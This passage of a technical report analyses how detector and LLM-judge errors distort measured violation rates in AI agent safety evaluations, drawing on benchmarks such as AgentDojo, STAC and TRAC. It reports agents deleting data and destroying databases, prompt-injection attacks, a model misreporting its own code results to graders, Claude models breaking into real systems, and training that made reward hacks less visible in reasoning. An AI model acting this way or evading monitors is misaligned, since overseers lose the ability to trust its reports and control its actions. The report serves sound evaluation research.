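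where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Exchanging the false positives and false negatives leaves F1 unchanged but reverses the bias. In the example of 1,000 traces, the evaluation flagged 97, of which 40 were among the 50 real violations, for an F1 of 0.54. If there had been 97 real violations and 50 flags, with the same overlap of 40, F1 would still be 0.54. But the measured rate would be about half the true rate, where before it was almost double.

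F1 also changes with the violation rate. On SafeDialBench-EN, SpecGuard had an F1 of 0.94 and WildGuard 0.65. With the same error rates but a true violation rate of 2%, WildGuard would score higher, at 0.51 to SpecGuard's 0.27.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not depend on the violation rate. It determines s − f, the rise in the measured rate for each one-point rise in the true rate, but not the zero-bias point, the true rate at which false positives and missed violations cancel out. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and so does one with 86% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. At a true rate of 2%, the measured rate would be 11.7% with the first detector and 2.7% with the second.

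A reader who knows s and f separately can calculate the bias for any assumed true rate, or invert the identity to estimate the true rate from the measured rate.

### One rate for many rules

Evaluators sometimes report the share of traces that break at least one of several rules. Each added rule creates another chance of a false alarm, just as each added test does in a laboratory panel that checks for many conditions.

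*Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulates a panel of 20 tests for different bacterial strains, each with 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.25%. The tests overestimated the prevalence of the rarest strains and underestimated that of the common ones. This fits the identity, under which each test has zero bias at a prevalence of 1.2%, since the simulated prevalences ranged from 0% to 3.8%.

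If an agent evaluation checked 20 rules with these error rates and independent errors, it would flag 4.9% of fully compliant traces and about 81% of traces that break exactly one rule. If no trace broke more than one, the measured combined rate would on average match the true rate when that rate was about 20%, and would be too high below that. The combined rate could therefore be too high even when the measured rates for the most frequently broken rules are too low.

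### Rates per opportunity

An agent that opens no incidents cannot leave one open, so a violation rate per trace can make an agent look safe because it did little. An alternative is to divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities to commit one. For the incident rule, this is the number of incidents left open divided by the number opened.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate for robot control models in simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. The per-episode rate is the share of runs that break at least one rule. The per-trigger rate is the number of violations divided by the number of times a rule begins to apply, such as when the robot grasps an object that it must then hold steadily. Both measures ranked the models the same way. But between the simplest kitchen tasks and the longest, the per-episode rate rose fivefold, from 12% to 60%,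 while the per-trigger rate rose only from about 0.03 to 0.075. Longer tasks gave the models more opportunities to break a rule, and the models were also more likely to break one at each opportunity.

With a per-trigger rate, a mistake in the predicate that triggers the rule can change the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose the agent leaves 100 of 1,000 incidents open, and the detector makes no mistakes about closings. The table shows how different errors in the "incident opened" label would affect the measured rate.

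| Error in the "incident opened" label | Apparent violations | Apparent openings | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Misses 5% of all openings, at random | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| Misses 5% of openings that a closing follows and 30% of the rest | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| Adds 200 false openings, none with a later closing | 300 | 1,200 | 25.0% |
| Adds 200 false openings, all with a later closing | 100 | 1,200 | 8.3% |

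Missing openings at random does no harm here, because it reduces both counts in the same proportion. False openings pull the measured rate towards the share of them that look like violations. If that share is g, and false openings make up a share w of all reported openings, then

measured rate = (1 − w) × (s × θ + f × (1 − θ)) + w × g,

where s, f and θ now refer to the real openings that the detector found.

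The last row of the table is an exception to the polarity rule from the previous section. A false "incident opened" label cannot change a trace's verdict from "violated" to "satisfied", but it can lower the rate per opportunity by adding an apparent success to the denominator.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they misclassify who belongs in a group. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) discusses comparing heart disease in smokers and non-smokers. If a study records a non-smoker as a smoker, that person is added to the denominator of the smokers' rate, and also to the numerator if the study records them as having heart disease. Studies of new infections use a test twice, first to decide who is uninfected and at risk, and later to decide who has become infected. In one example from *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal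 Studies*, a test with perfect sensitivity and 87% specificity raises the apparent rate of new cases from 0.10 to 0.22 per animal per unit of time.

False triggers can occur even when the detector has very good data. Huang and colleagues' monitor reads contacts and positions directly from the simulator, but contact with a held object can disappear for a single 50-millisecond step. A simple predicate would record this as a release. The monitor therefore ignores some brief changes, and it does not count an apparent release if the object stayed in the gripper until the grasp resumed.

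A low measured violation rate puts a rough upper limit on the monitor's false positive rate. When Huang and colleagues ran the monitor on recordings of people operating the robots in the kitchen tasks, it reported violations in 0.73% of rule checks, compared with 6.6% for the control models. As long as the monitor flags real violations at least as often as it flags compliant behaviour, its false positive rate on those recordings cannot exceed 0.73%. A human reviewer also confirmed every violation it reported there. The limit may not hold for the control models' runs, where failed attempts involved more retries, repeated grasps and accidental contacts.

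Per-trigger rates can also exceed 100%, because one trigger may lead to several violations. For the rule against touching clean items after raw food, Huang and colleagues counted between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per trigger. The identity does not apply to these rates, because it assumes each item either is or is not a violation. A single false report that the robot touched raw food could add several false violations to the total.

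## How accurate are the detectors used on agents today?

Detectors in published studies range from ones that label 99% of steps correctly to judges that report mistakes in most mistake-free runs. Some studies check individual labels against a simulator's records, others check verdicts on whole traces against human reviewers' judgments, and several report violation rates without checking the detector.

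### Step labels in three simulated environments

Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models as detectors for TRAC. Agents worked in three text environments: a delivery-planning problem called IPC-Trucks, a cooking game in TextWorld and a thermometer exercise in ScienceWorld. Because these environments are simulated, code can read from the state which predicates are true at every step, and the study used these exact labels as the reference. The table shows the share of labels each model got right.

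| Detector | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better wherever ability was the limit.

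Step accuracy counts misses and false reports together. Under the credential rule, a detector with 99% step accuracy might flag no clean traces if all its errors are misses. If its errors are all false reports, at 1% of steps, it might flag up to half of all clean 50-step traces.

In IPC-Trucks, all six models scored between 0.77 and 0.79, whereas in TextWorld the smallest model was 11 points behind the next. If the models had failed in IPC-Trucks for lack of ability, the larger ones should have done better, so a difficulty common to all six seems more likely. It may come from the labelling prompt, which has the models judge whether an action satisfies a proposition. Several of the 27 rules in IPC-Trucks depend on the state of the world, such as whether an area of the truck is free, and a single action may not show that. Another possible cause is that the reference code tests something slightly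 different from what the predicate's wording describes.

Models with equal scores may have made different mistakes. Two detectors that each get 22% of yes-or-no labels wrong could disagree on as many as 44% of them. A label-by-label comparison would show how much the models' errors overlap, but Alamdari and colleagues report only the averages. The overlap affects how much combining models would improve the labels. A majority vote among three detectors with 78% accuracy would be right 88% of the time if their errors were independent. If they all made the same errors, the vote would still be right only 78% of the time, and their agreement would make the wrong labels look well supported.

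### Why TRAC's guarantee needs perfect labels

TRAC checks a trace by rewriting the formula after each step, a technique called progression. The new formula is the condition the rest of the run must meet for the original rule to hold. In the six-step example, the deletion rule starts as "no deletion before an approval". Steps 1 and 2 leave it unchanged, and the approval at step 3 reduces it to "true", so TRAC returns "satisfied". If the detector misses the approval, the formula stays unchanged until the deletion at step 4 reduces it to "false".

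The soundness theorem relies on a property of progression: a sequence of labels satisfies a formula exactly when the remaining labels satisfy the rewritten formula. This property applies to the agent's behavior only if the labels match what happened, so the theorem assumes a perfect detector and has no weaker version for nearly perfect ones.

### TRAC compared with judges that read the whole log

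Despite the label errors, TRAC's verdicts were better than those of judges that read the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues compared the methods on 40 runs, using TRAC with exact labels as the reference. TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments, and with a small model as its detector it outperformed the largest models used as judges.

Giving the judges the exact labels for every step did not reliably improve their F1, so labels were not their main problem. In separate tests of how the distance between events affects judges, smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, even on a rule that required only that one event follow another. Larger models handled that rule but not a more complex one.

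These results support dividing the work between a detector and a formula, but they do not include the error rates an evaluator needs to interpret a violation rate. The F1 calculation counts both correctly identified violations and correctly identified satisfactions as true positives, so an evaluator cannot tell from the F1 score how often TRAC flagged a compliant run.

### A coded detector on recorded attacks

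Coded detectors make mistakes too. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran a formula checker on recorded runs from three safety benchmarks in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Their five rules resemble the deletion rule. They forbid an agent to delete data, switch off a protection, move money, send data out or change a device's settings without earlier approval. The detector assigns predicates by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the names of the tools the agent calls.

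The team checked the detector against 54 tool names that they had labelled by hand without looking at the outcomes. Its precision was 90% and its sensitivity was 84%. Both rates are calculated over tool names rather than steps or traces, so a mistake about a tool that agents call in every run counts the same as one about a tool they rarely use.

The trace-level results come mainly from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The runs used GPT-4o with no defence, and the rules were checked against the benchmark's record of whether the attacker's task had succeeded. At least one rule fired on 1,354 of the 1,931 runs with a successful attack (70.1%) and on 36 of the 123 runs with no attack (29.3%, 95% interval 22% to 38%).

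The 29.3% is a false positive rate for detecting attacks, not broken rules. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message at the start and no later chance to ask for permission, so its logs contain no approvals. Every rule of the form "no risky action before approval" therefore becomes "no risky action", and an agent that pays a bill at the user's request breaks it. These false alarms come from the benchmark's design and the choice of rule, so a better detector would not prevent them.

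The rates also varied widely by task group. In banking, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of attack-free runs. In travel, where agents seldom move money or send data, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. The attack-free samples are small, with about 25 runs in banking, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance.

The results also depended on how tools were assigned to predicates. Across four assignments tested by Kekatos and colleagues, the detector caught 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks and flagged 26.0% to 43.9% of attack-free runs. An earlier version had treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched the names of tools for Slack, the messaging service. It had also mistaken some read-only tools for approvals or payments. Correcting both mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of attack-free runs flagged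 from 31.7% to 29.3%. Both changes fit the polarity rule, since false approvals hide violations and false payments create spurious ones.

A refined payment rule reduced false alarms by firing only when the agent sends money to someone who has not appeared earlier as a payee or sender in the account data. In the banking runs, it fired on 6 of 25 attack-free runs (24%), compared with 11 (44%) for the general payment rule, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Because 25 runs is a small sample, the team also pooled 700 attack-free banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo. In that larger set, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it fires only where the general rule does.

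The rules missed many unsafe cases in the other two benchmarks. STAC contains 483 recorded attacks, each built from steps that look harmless on their own, and the rules caught the final harmful step in 347 (71.8%). Four separate formula checkers flagged the same 347, so an error in the temporal logic is unlikely. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false positives. In R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones. Many of the unsafe cases in R-Judge involve bad advice or leaked private information, which can't be detected from tool names.

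An approval in a conversation is also hard to define. Only six STAC runs call a tool that looks like an approval. A loose keyword search of the users' messages finds approval language in 70 runs and a stricter search finds it in 39, but it comes before the harmful step in only three. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the first change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires agents to ask for permission. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so the permission exists only as text. To test the database agent's deletion rule on such runs, an evaluator needs a detector that can interpret the messages.

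### Judges compared with human reviewers on whole runs

The largest comparison of detectors with human labels covers task mistakes, not safety violations. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved their disagreements. Six language models then read the same runs and either identified the first mistaken step or reported no mistake.

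The paper gives precision and sensitivity for each judge. Together with the numbers of runs with and without a mistake, these determine the trace-level false positive rate:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (runs with a mistake / runs without) × (1 − precision) / precision.

The next table applies this formula. Each pair gives the share of runs that the judge flagged, first among runs with a mistake and then among runs without one.

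| Judge | Software engineering | Computer use | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% / 48% | 97% / 70% | 82% / 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% / 34% | 93% / 58% | 63% / 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% / 17% | 92% / 51% | 58% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% / 55% | 98% / 80% | 79% / 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% / 39% | 92% / 72% | 68% / 23% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% / 55% | 84% / 62% | 71% / 19% |

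On the computer-use runs, every judge reported a mistake in more than half of the runs where the reviewers had found none. The software runs contained a mistake 51% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 would have reported a failure rate of about 25%, and GPT-5.5 about 69%.

Much of this doesn't show in F1 scores. GPT-5.5's F1 on the computer-use runs was 87%, but 75% of those runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. Two of the six judges scored lower than that. On the software runs, flagging every run would score 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better. Rahman and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that judges detect failure far more reliably in computer use than in software engineering, but most of the difference comes from how common mistakes were in the two sets.

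The two human reviewers also disagreed at times about whether a run contained a mistake. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. The published rates imply kappas between the judges and the final human labels of about 0.15 to 0.28 for software, 0.24 to 0.46 for computer use and 0.44 to 0.68 for bioinformatics. The bioinformatics runs were much shorter, averaging about ten steps. The people labelling them could also see suggestions from a language model, which may have moved their labels closer to the judges' answers.

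Judges were even less reliable at locating the first mistake in a run. None identified the exact step in more than 27% of the faulty software runs or 33% of the faulty computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's score on software runs from 22% to 49%. An answer a few steps off may be good enough for debugging an agent, but it can change the verdict under a rule about order. If the rule requires approval before a deletion, for example, placing the approval one step too late can make a compliant run look like a violation.

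These rates may not hold for safety rules, because deciding whether a code change was a mistake, given what the agent knew at the time, is probably harder than deciding whether the agent read a credential. But if a judge with the error rates from the software runs checked an agent that broke a rule in 2% of its runs, the measured violation rate would be 17% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% with GPT-5.5.

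Training a detector for the task may help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to label each step as correct or incorrect. About 91% of the steps in its training data were correct, so they had to keep it from learning to approve everything. They rewarded the product of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps, which is zero for a detector that approves everything, whereas the average would be 0.5. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the six large judges. It was also better at choosing the best of several attempts at a task, raising success on Terminal-Bench from 82% to 90%, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, choosing the best attempt only requires ranking the attempts correctly, and a detector that ranks well can still misplace the threshold between good and bad runs, which would distort a violation rate.

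### Two judges, two counts of unsafe actions

Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions in their full collection of 2,518 runs. They used a keyword search to find candidates, and a language model judged each one in the context of the whole run. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 65 actions as unsafe, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases.

Rahman and colleagues then counted the runs that solved the task but caused irreversible damage on the way. The count was between 3 and 14, depending on which of two Gemini models judged the runs. They disclose this disagreement and report the count as a range. About 1,150 runs solved their task, so the measured rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. Because the event is so rare, a handful of disputed cases can change the rate almost fivefold. The true rate could also lie outside this range, since two judges from the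 same developer may miss the same things.

The human labels could not settle the question, because the reviewers were looking for mistakes in how the agent did its task. They marked 54% of the 65 unsafe actions as correct steps. Deleting someone else's files to free disk space, for example, may be a sensible step in the agent's task, so a label that is right about task progress can be wrong about safety.

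In the audit, a search for known commands alone would have missed 77% of the destructive actions the main judge identified. An agent can destroy a table's contents by overwriting a file or running a script, so the predicate "production table deleted" is easy to detect only if the evaluator has thought of every way to delete one.

### Which violation checks inherit a model's errors

Many evaluations combine coded checks with a language model, and readers need to know which results depend on each. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark for sales agents, is unusually clear about this. It tests whether an agent that can state a rule also follows it in a conversation of up to six turns with a simulated customer. Code records every completed tool action, and an agent gets no credit for claiming an action that is not in the record.

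Some checks use only code. For example, the tool call and the recorded consent state are enough to show that an agent tried to register a customer who had not consented. Other checks first use a language model to read the conversation. The model may extract the agent's claim that a document has been sent, which code then compares with the record. It may detect that the agent is still selling, which code treats as a violation if the customer has already declined. In the largest group of checks, the model identifies an act and a fixed table translates it into a violation. In every check that uses a model, a misreading can change the result, however reliable the code is.

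The model's errors therefore affect the measured rate of serious violations, but not the results for tool use or for how a conversation ended. To limit false reports, Qin and Zhao require the model to quote the exact words that show a violation. This prevents it from inventing evidence, but it can still misinterpret a real sentence or miss a violation. They identified 114 of 10,944 conversations (1%) in which the model may have misread a negation, and warn that this count covers only one kind of error.

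The measured rates of serious violations were between 68% and 93% for the eight models tested. Qin and Zhao have not released human labels that would show how many of the reports are correct. A low measured rate can give a useful upper bound on a detector's false positive rate, as with the recordings of human-operated robots, but the lowest rate here, from a variant without a sales objective, was 54%, which is too high to be useful for this.

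By contrast, Elkoussy and Perez's main benchmark leaves almost no room for label errors. A program generates each task together with a correct sequence of tool calls, and the predicates compare the agent's calls with that sequence. To test whether a trace supported the agent's answer, they used a judge, asking it five times per trace and averaging the results. Averaging reduces random variation in the judge's answers but does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

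### What happens to unresolved cases

A judge sometimes cannot decide whether a violation occurred, and evaluators treat these cases in different ways. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, 2026) studied whether reusable written instructions, called skills, make agents more likely to take forbidden actions when a user asks for something harmful. They used code to check for violations visible in tool arguments, results or changes to the environment, and a language model to judge those that needed interpretation. The model was not told whether the agent had skills. They left a run out of the calculation if it had an unresolved case and no other violation.

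Suppose that, of N runs, v are identified as violations and u are unresolved. Leaving out the unresolved runs gives a violation rate of v / (N − u). If all the other verdicts are correct, the true rate is between v / N (if none of the unresolved runs contains a violation) and (v + u) / N (if all of them do).

Unresolved runs can noticeably change a measured violation rate. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues report that skills raised gpt-oss-20b's violation rate from 8.4% to 13.5%. There were 101 requests, but no whole number of violations out of 101 gives either percentage. The closest fits are 8 violations in 95 runs without skills and 13 in 96 with them, which would leave six and five runs missing. If all the missing runs were unresolved, the true rate could be anywhere from 7.9% to 13.9% without skills and from 12.9% to 17.8% with them. These ranges overlap,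 so the missing runs could account for the whole increase. The rates for Qwen3-30B, 22.8% and 30.7%, fit all 101 runs.

Qin and Zhao keep failed runs in the denominator. About 2% of their conversations ended because the agent failed to function, its output could not be read or the run's state was corrupted. These conversations never count as compliant, and they count as serious violations only if the evaluator found a serious violation before the conversation ended. Failed runs can therefore lower both the compliance rate and the violation rate. Kekatos and colleagues instead excluded 96 of 6,899 AgentDojo runs because the agent had called no tools. An agent that calls no tools cannot break a rule against risky actions, so excluding these runs slightly raises the share of runs on which a rule fires.

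### Few studies test detectors on ordinary, compliant runs

For a well-behaved agent, an evaluator most needs the detector's trace-level false positive rate on ordinary runs, because it sets the floor of the measured violation rate. The studies above seldom provide it. Alamdari and colleagues report label accuracy and F1. STAC contains only attacks. Qin and Zhao's published results all come from situations where a rule forbids or restricts what the agent is under pressure to do, and they reserved for development the cases in which the action is allowed. Rahman and colleagues' data give false positive rates, but for task mistakes and on runs chosen so that many contain a mistake.

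The attack-free AgentDojo runs come closest, but there are only 123 of them and their logs contain no approvals. Li and colleagues' tests of SpecGuard also give a rate for clean traces, though those traces are conversations rather than runs of an agent using tools.

Developers could often fill the gap with data they already have. If they publish a detector's precision, its sensitivity and the share of traces it flags, all for the same kind of traces, readers can calculate the false positive rate. In the example of 1,000 database runs, the evaluation flagged 9.7% with a precision of 41% and a sensitivity of 80%. The true violation rate is then 9.7% × 0.41 / 0.80, or 5%, and the detector wrongly flagged 6% of the compliant runs. Precision alone is easier to obtain, because reviewers need to read only the flagged traces, but it doesn't measure missed violations. Zhang and colleagues did a partial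 check of this kind by reading 24 runs in which skills had apparently led to a violation although the agent did not complete the harmful task. They confirmed a violation in each.

Zhang and colleagues also paired each of their 316 harmful requests with a harmless one, and the agents attempted both. For the harmless requests, they report only how often the agent completed the task. Applying the same violation checks to those runs would have given a rough upper limit on each benchmark's false positive rate without new experiments.

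## Can detector errors make the wrong agent look safer?

Developers often use safety evaluations to compare agents, such as a new version with the old one. If the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on both agents' traces, the measured difference in violation rates is smaller than the true difference, but the safer agent still tends to have the lower measured rate. If the detector's error rates differ between the agents, the more dangerous agent can look safer, and collecting more traces does not correct this.

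### Equal error rates shrink the difference

Epidemiologists call detector error non-differential when the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f are the same in both groups. The difference between the two measured rates is then, on average,

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

With a trace sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 6%, s − f is 0.74. Two agents that break the deletion rule in 5% and 10% of traces have measured rates of 9.7% and 13.4%, so the true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3.7. The order stays correct as long as the detector flags violating traces at a higher rate than compliant ones. The errors distort ratios more than differences. The second agent breaks the rule twice as often as the first, but its measured rate is only 38% higher.

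A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. In this example, the evaluator would need about 2.7 times as many traces per agent as with a perfect detector to get equally strong evidence of a difference.

### Unequal error rates can reverse the order

Suppose agent A breaks the rule in 4% of its traces and agent B in 6%, but the detector is much better at catching A's violations. The table gives the measured rates and two attempts to correct them with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts f from the measured rate and divides the result by s − f.

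| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 4% | 6% |
| Trace sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Trace false positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Measured violation rate | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 70% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Corrected with each agent's own sensitivity | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Agent B looks safer although it breaks the rule 50% more often than A. If the detector has 90% sensitivity on A's traces, this happens whenever its sensitivity on B's traces is below about 60%. With 10,000 traces per agent, a typical 95% confidence interval for the measured difference would run from about 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points in B's favour.

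Correcting with pooled error rates cannot fix the agents' order, because it subtracts the same number from both measured rates and divides both by the same number. Here it widens the false gap slightly, from 0.6 to 0.9 points. Only correcting with a separate sensitivity for each agent recovers the true rates.

When violations are rare, differences between agents in the detector's false positive rate bias the comparison more than differences in its sensitivity. At a true violation rate of 5%, raising the false positive rate f by one percentage point raises the measured rate by 0.95 points, while raising the sensitivity s by one point raises it by only 0.05. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% on one agent and 4% on another can therefore make the first agent look safer even if its true violation rate is two points higher.

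### Shared corrections on real data

Checking a detector separately for every agent takes a lot of work, so evaluators have a reason to measure its error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when that condition fails.

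If an evaluator corrects agent A's measured rate with error rates from agent B, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias, in this notation, is

bias = [θ_A × (s_A − s_B) + (1 − θ_A) × (f_A − f_B)] / (s_B − f_B).

For the two agents in the table, the formula gives 0.04 × 0.40 / 0.49, or 3.3 points, so A's corrected rate would be 7.3% instead of the true 4%. The divisor s_B − f_B, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags violations and compliant traces equally often, so a weak detector magnifies any mismatch between the agents.

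Fiedler simulated judges that compare two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the judge was right about 65% of the time on the first model's answers and 80% on the second's. With that judge, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

The study also used real answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. The next table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge. All estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the differences do not match the columns exactly.

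| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's uncorrected figure | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, with separate checks for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

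The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Qwen scored higher even though it was the weaker model. The shared correction divided this false gap by a J of 0.38, which made it 2.6 times as large. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided a confident wrong ranking, but J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference.

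Mathematics was a milder case, but more worrying in one way because the mismatch in error rates was harder to detect. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, so a routine check would not have ruled out equal error rates. Yet the models' true accuracies differed by just 0.3 points, and the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check used about 430 questions per model, and the interval for the difference in J was still 27 points wide. A check on a few dozen traces would have little chance of detecting a mismatch large enough to matter.

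Across four subjects and two judges, the uncorrected comparison favoured the wrong model in five of eight cases. The shared correction favoured the wrong model in the same five cases because it cannot change the sign of a difference. PPI++ was wrong twice, both times in mathematics, where its estimates were within a point of zero.

A comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, used as the judge, overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. These errors almost cancelled, so the measured difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. An evaluator who checked only the difference would have missed the judge's errors.

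These are judgments of exam answers, not of agents' conduct, and J was low in several subjects. The bias formula suggests that the main risk would be different for safety rules. A difference in sensitivity causes the most bias when most answers are correct, but a difference in false positive rates causes more when few traces contain a violation.

### Longer runs change the error rate

A detector with the same error rate at every step can still make one agent look safer than another, because longer runs give it more chances to report a false violation. Suppose two agents never read credentials outside their sandboxes, but one takes 20 steps per run and the other takes 100. If the detector falsely reports a read at 0.2% of steps, and its errors are independent, an evaluation that flags every run with at least one reported read will flag 3.9% of the first agent's runs and 18.1% of the second's.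 The second agent then appears almost five times as dangerous as the first.

Trace length is a confounder here because it differs between the agents and also affects their measured violation rates. Checking individual labels would not expose the problem, since the step error rates are identical. An evaluator has to compare error rates on whole traces, or at least compare trace lengths.

Under the deletion rule, the bias can make the slower agent look safer. In the earlier example of false approvals, trace sensitivity was 78% when 20 steps preceded the deletion and 35% when 100 did. Ignoring false positives, two agents that each delete a table without approval in 5% of runs would have measured rates of about 3.9% for the faster agent and 1.7% for the slower one. The ranking of the same two agents could therefore reverse depending on which rule the evaluator checks.

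Cutting every run to its first 20 steps would equalise the false positive rates under the credential rule, but it would discard any real violation that came later. Counting violations per 1,000 steps keeps the later steps and would give both compliant agents the same measured rate of two per 1,000, but it does not measure how many runs contain a violation.

### Writing style, related judges and updated detectors

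Agents also differ in how they describe their own work. Fu and colleagues showed that editing the text of a run, without changing any action, could flip a language-model judge's verdict. If one agent habitually describes its work as careful and authorised while another writes terse logs, the judge may make different mistakes about each. Zhang and colleagues hid from the judge whether an agent had skills. Hiding the agents' names in the same way would not remove this source of error, because the judge would still read what the agents wrote.

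Human reviewers can also be misled by a model's account of its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a researcher's review of runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. At first the flags looked like false positives because the model's account seemed honest. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and the flags were correct. If the first impressions had been used as reference labels, a validation sample would have overstated the grader's false positive rate for this model, and a correction based on that rate would have made the model look safer than it was.

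Error rates may also differ between agents when the judge is related to one of them, since a judge may share the blind spots of a model from the same developer. Anthropic used a related judge when it searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar severity.

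Finding four out of four is weak evidence of high sensitivity. Even if the known incidents were a random sample of all incidents, the result would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40%. But the known incidents were probably easier to find than average, because earlier searches had already found them. The search also doesn't show whether Claude is better or worse at catching Claude than at catching other models, which a comparison between developers would depend on.

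Fiedler's data don't show that a judge is always lenient toward a related model. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, comes from the same family as Gemma 3. In biology, it accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 97.5% of Qwen's, almost the same rates as Mistral Large. Since judges from two different developers showed this pattern, the cause may lie in Gemma 3's answers. For example, a judge that sees only the reasoning may reject a correct answer because the reasoning is thin or faulty. Both judges put Qwen ahead by more than 11 points, so adding a judge from an unrelated developer would have made the wrong ranking look better supported.

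Evaluators can introduce differential error by changing detectors between versions of an agent. With the error rates that Li and colleagues measured, an agent with a true violation rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 12.4% with SpecGuard and 1.9% with WildGuard. A developer who graded last year's agent with SpecGuard and this year's with WildGuard would report a large improvement even if the true rate had not changed. The developer can avoid this by running the new detector on the old traces, if they have been kept.

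### Training that changes what the agent writes

Training can make an agent's violations harder to see without making them rarer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model. Google analysed reward hacks, ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

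The results are easy to misread, because they use three different measures:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% over the course of training.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a share of hacks, not of all runs.

A detector that reads only the reasoning, flags every hack the model mentions and never raises a false alarm would have a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. If the model hacked in 10% of runs at the start, and hacking rose by 26%, in line with the solution features, to 12.6%, the measured rate would fall from 8.9% to 8.0%. A developer comparing the two versions would see an improvement of about 10% even though hacking had become more common.

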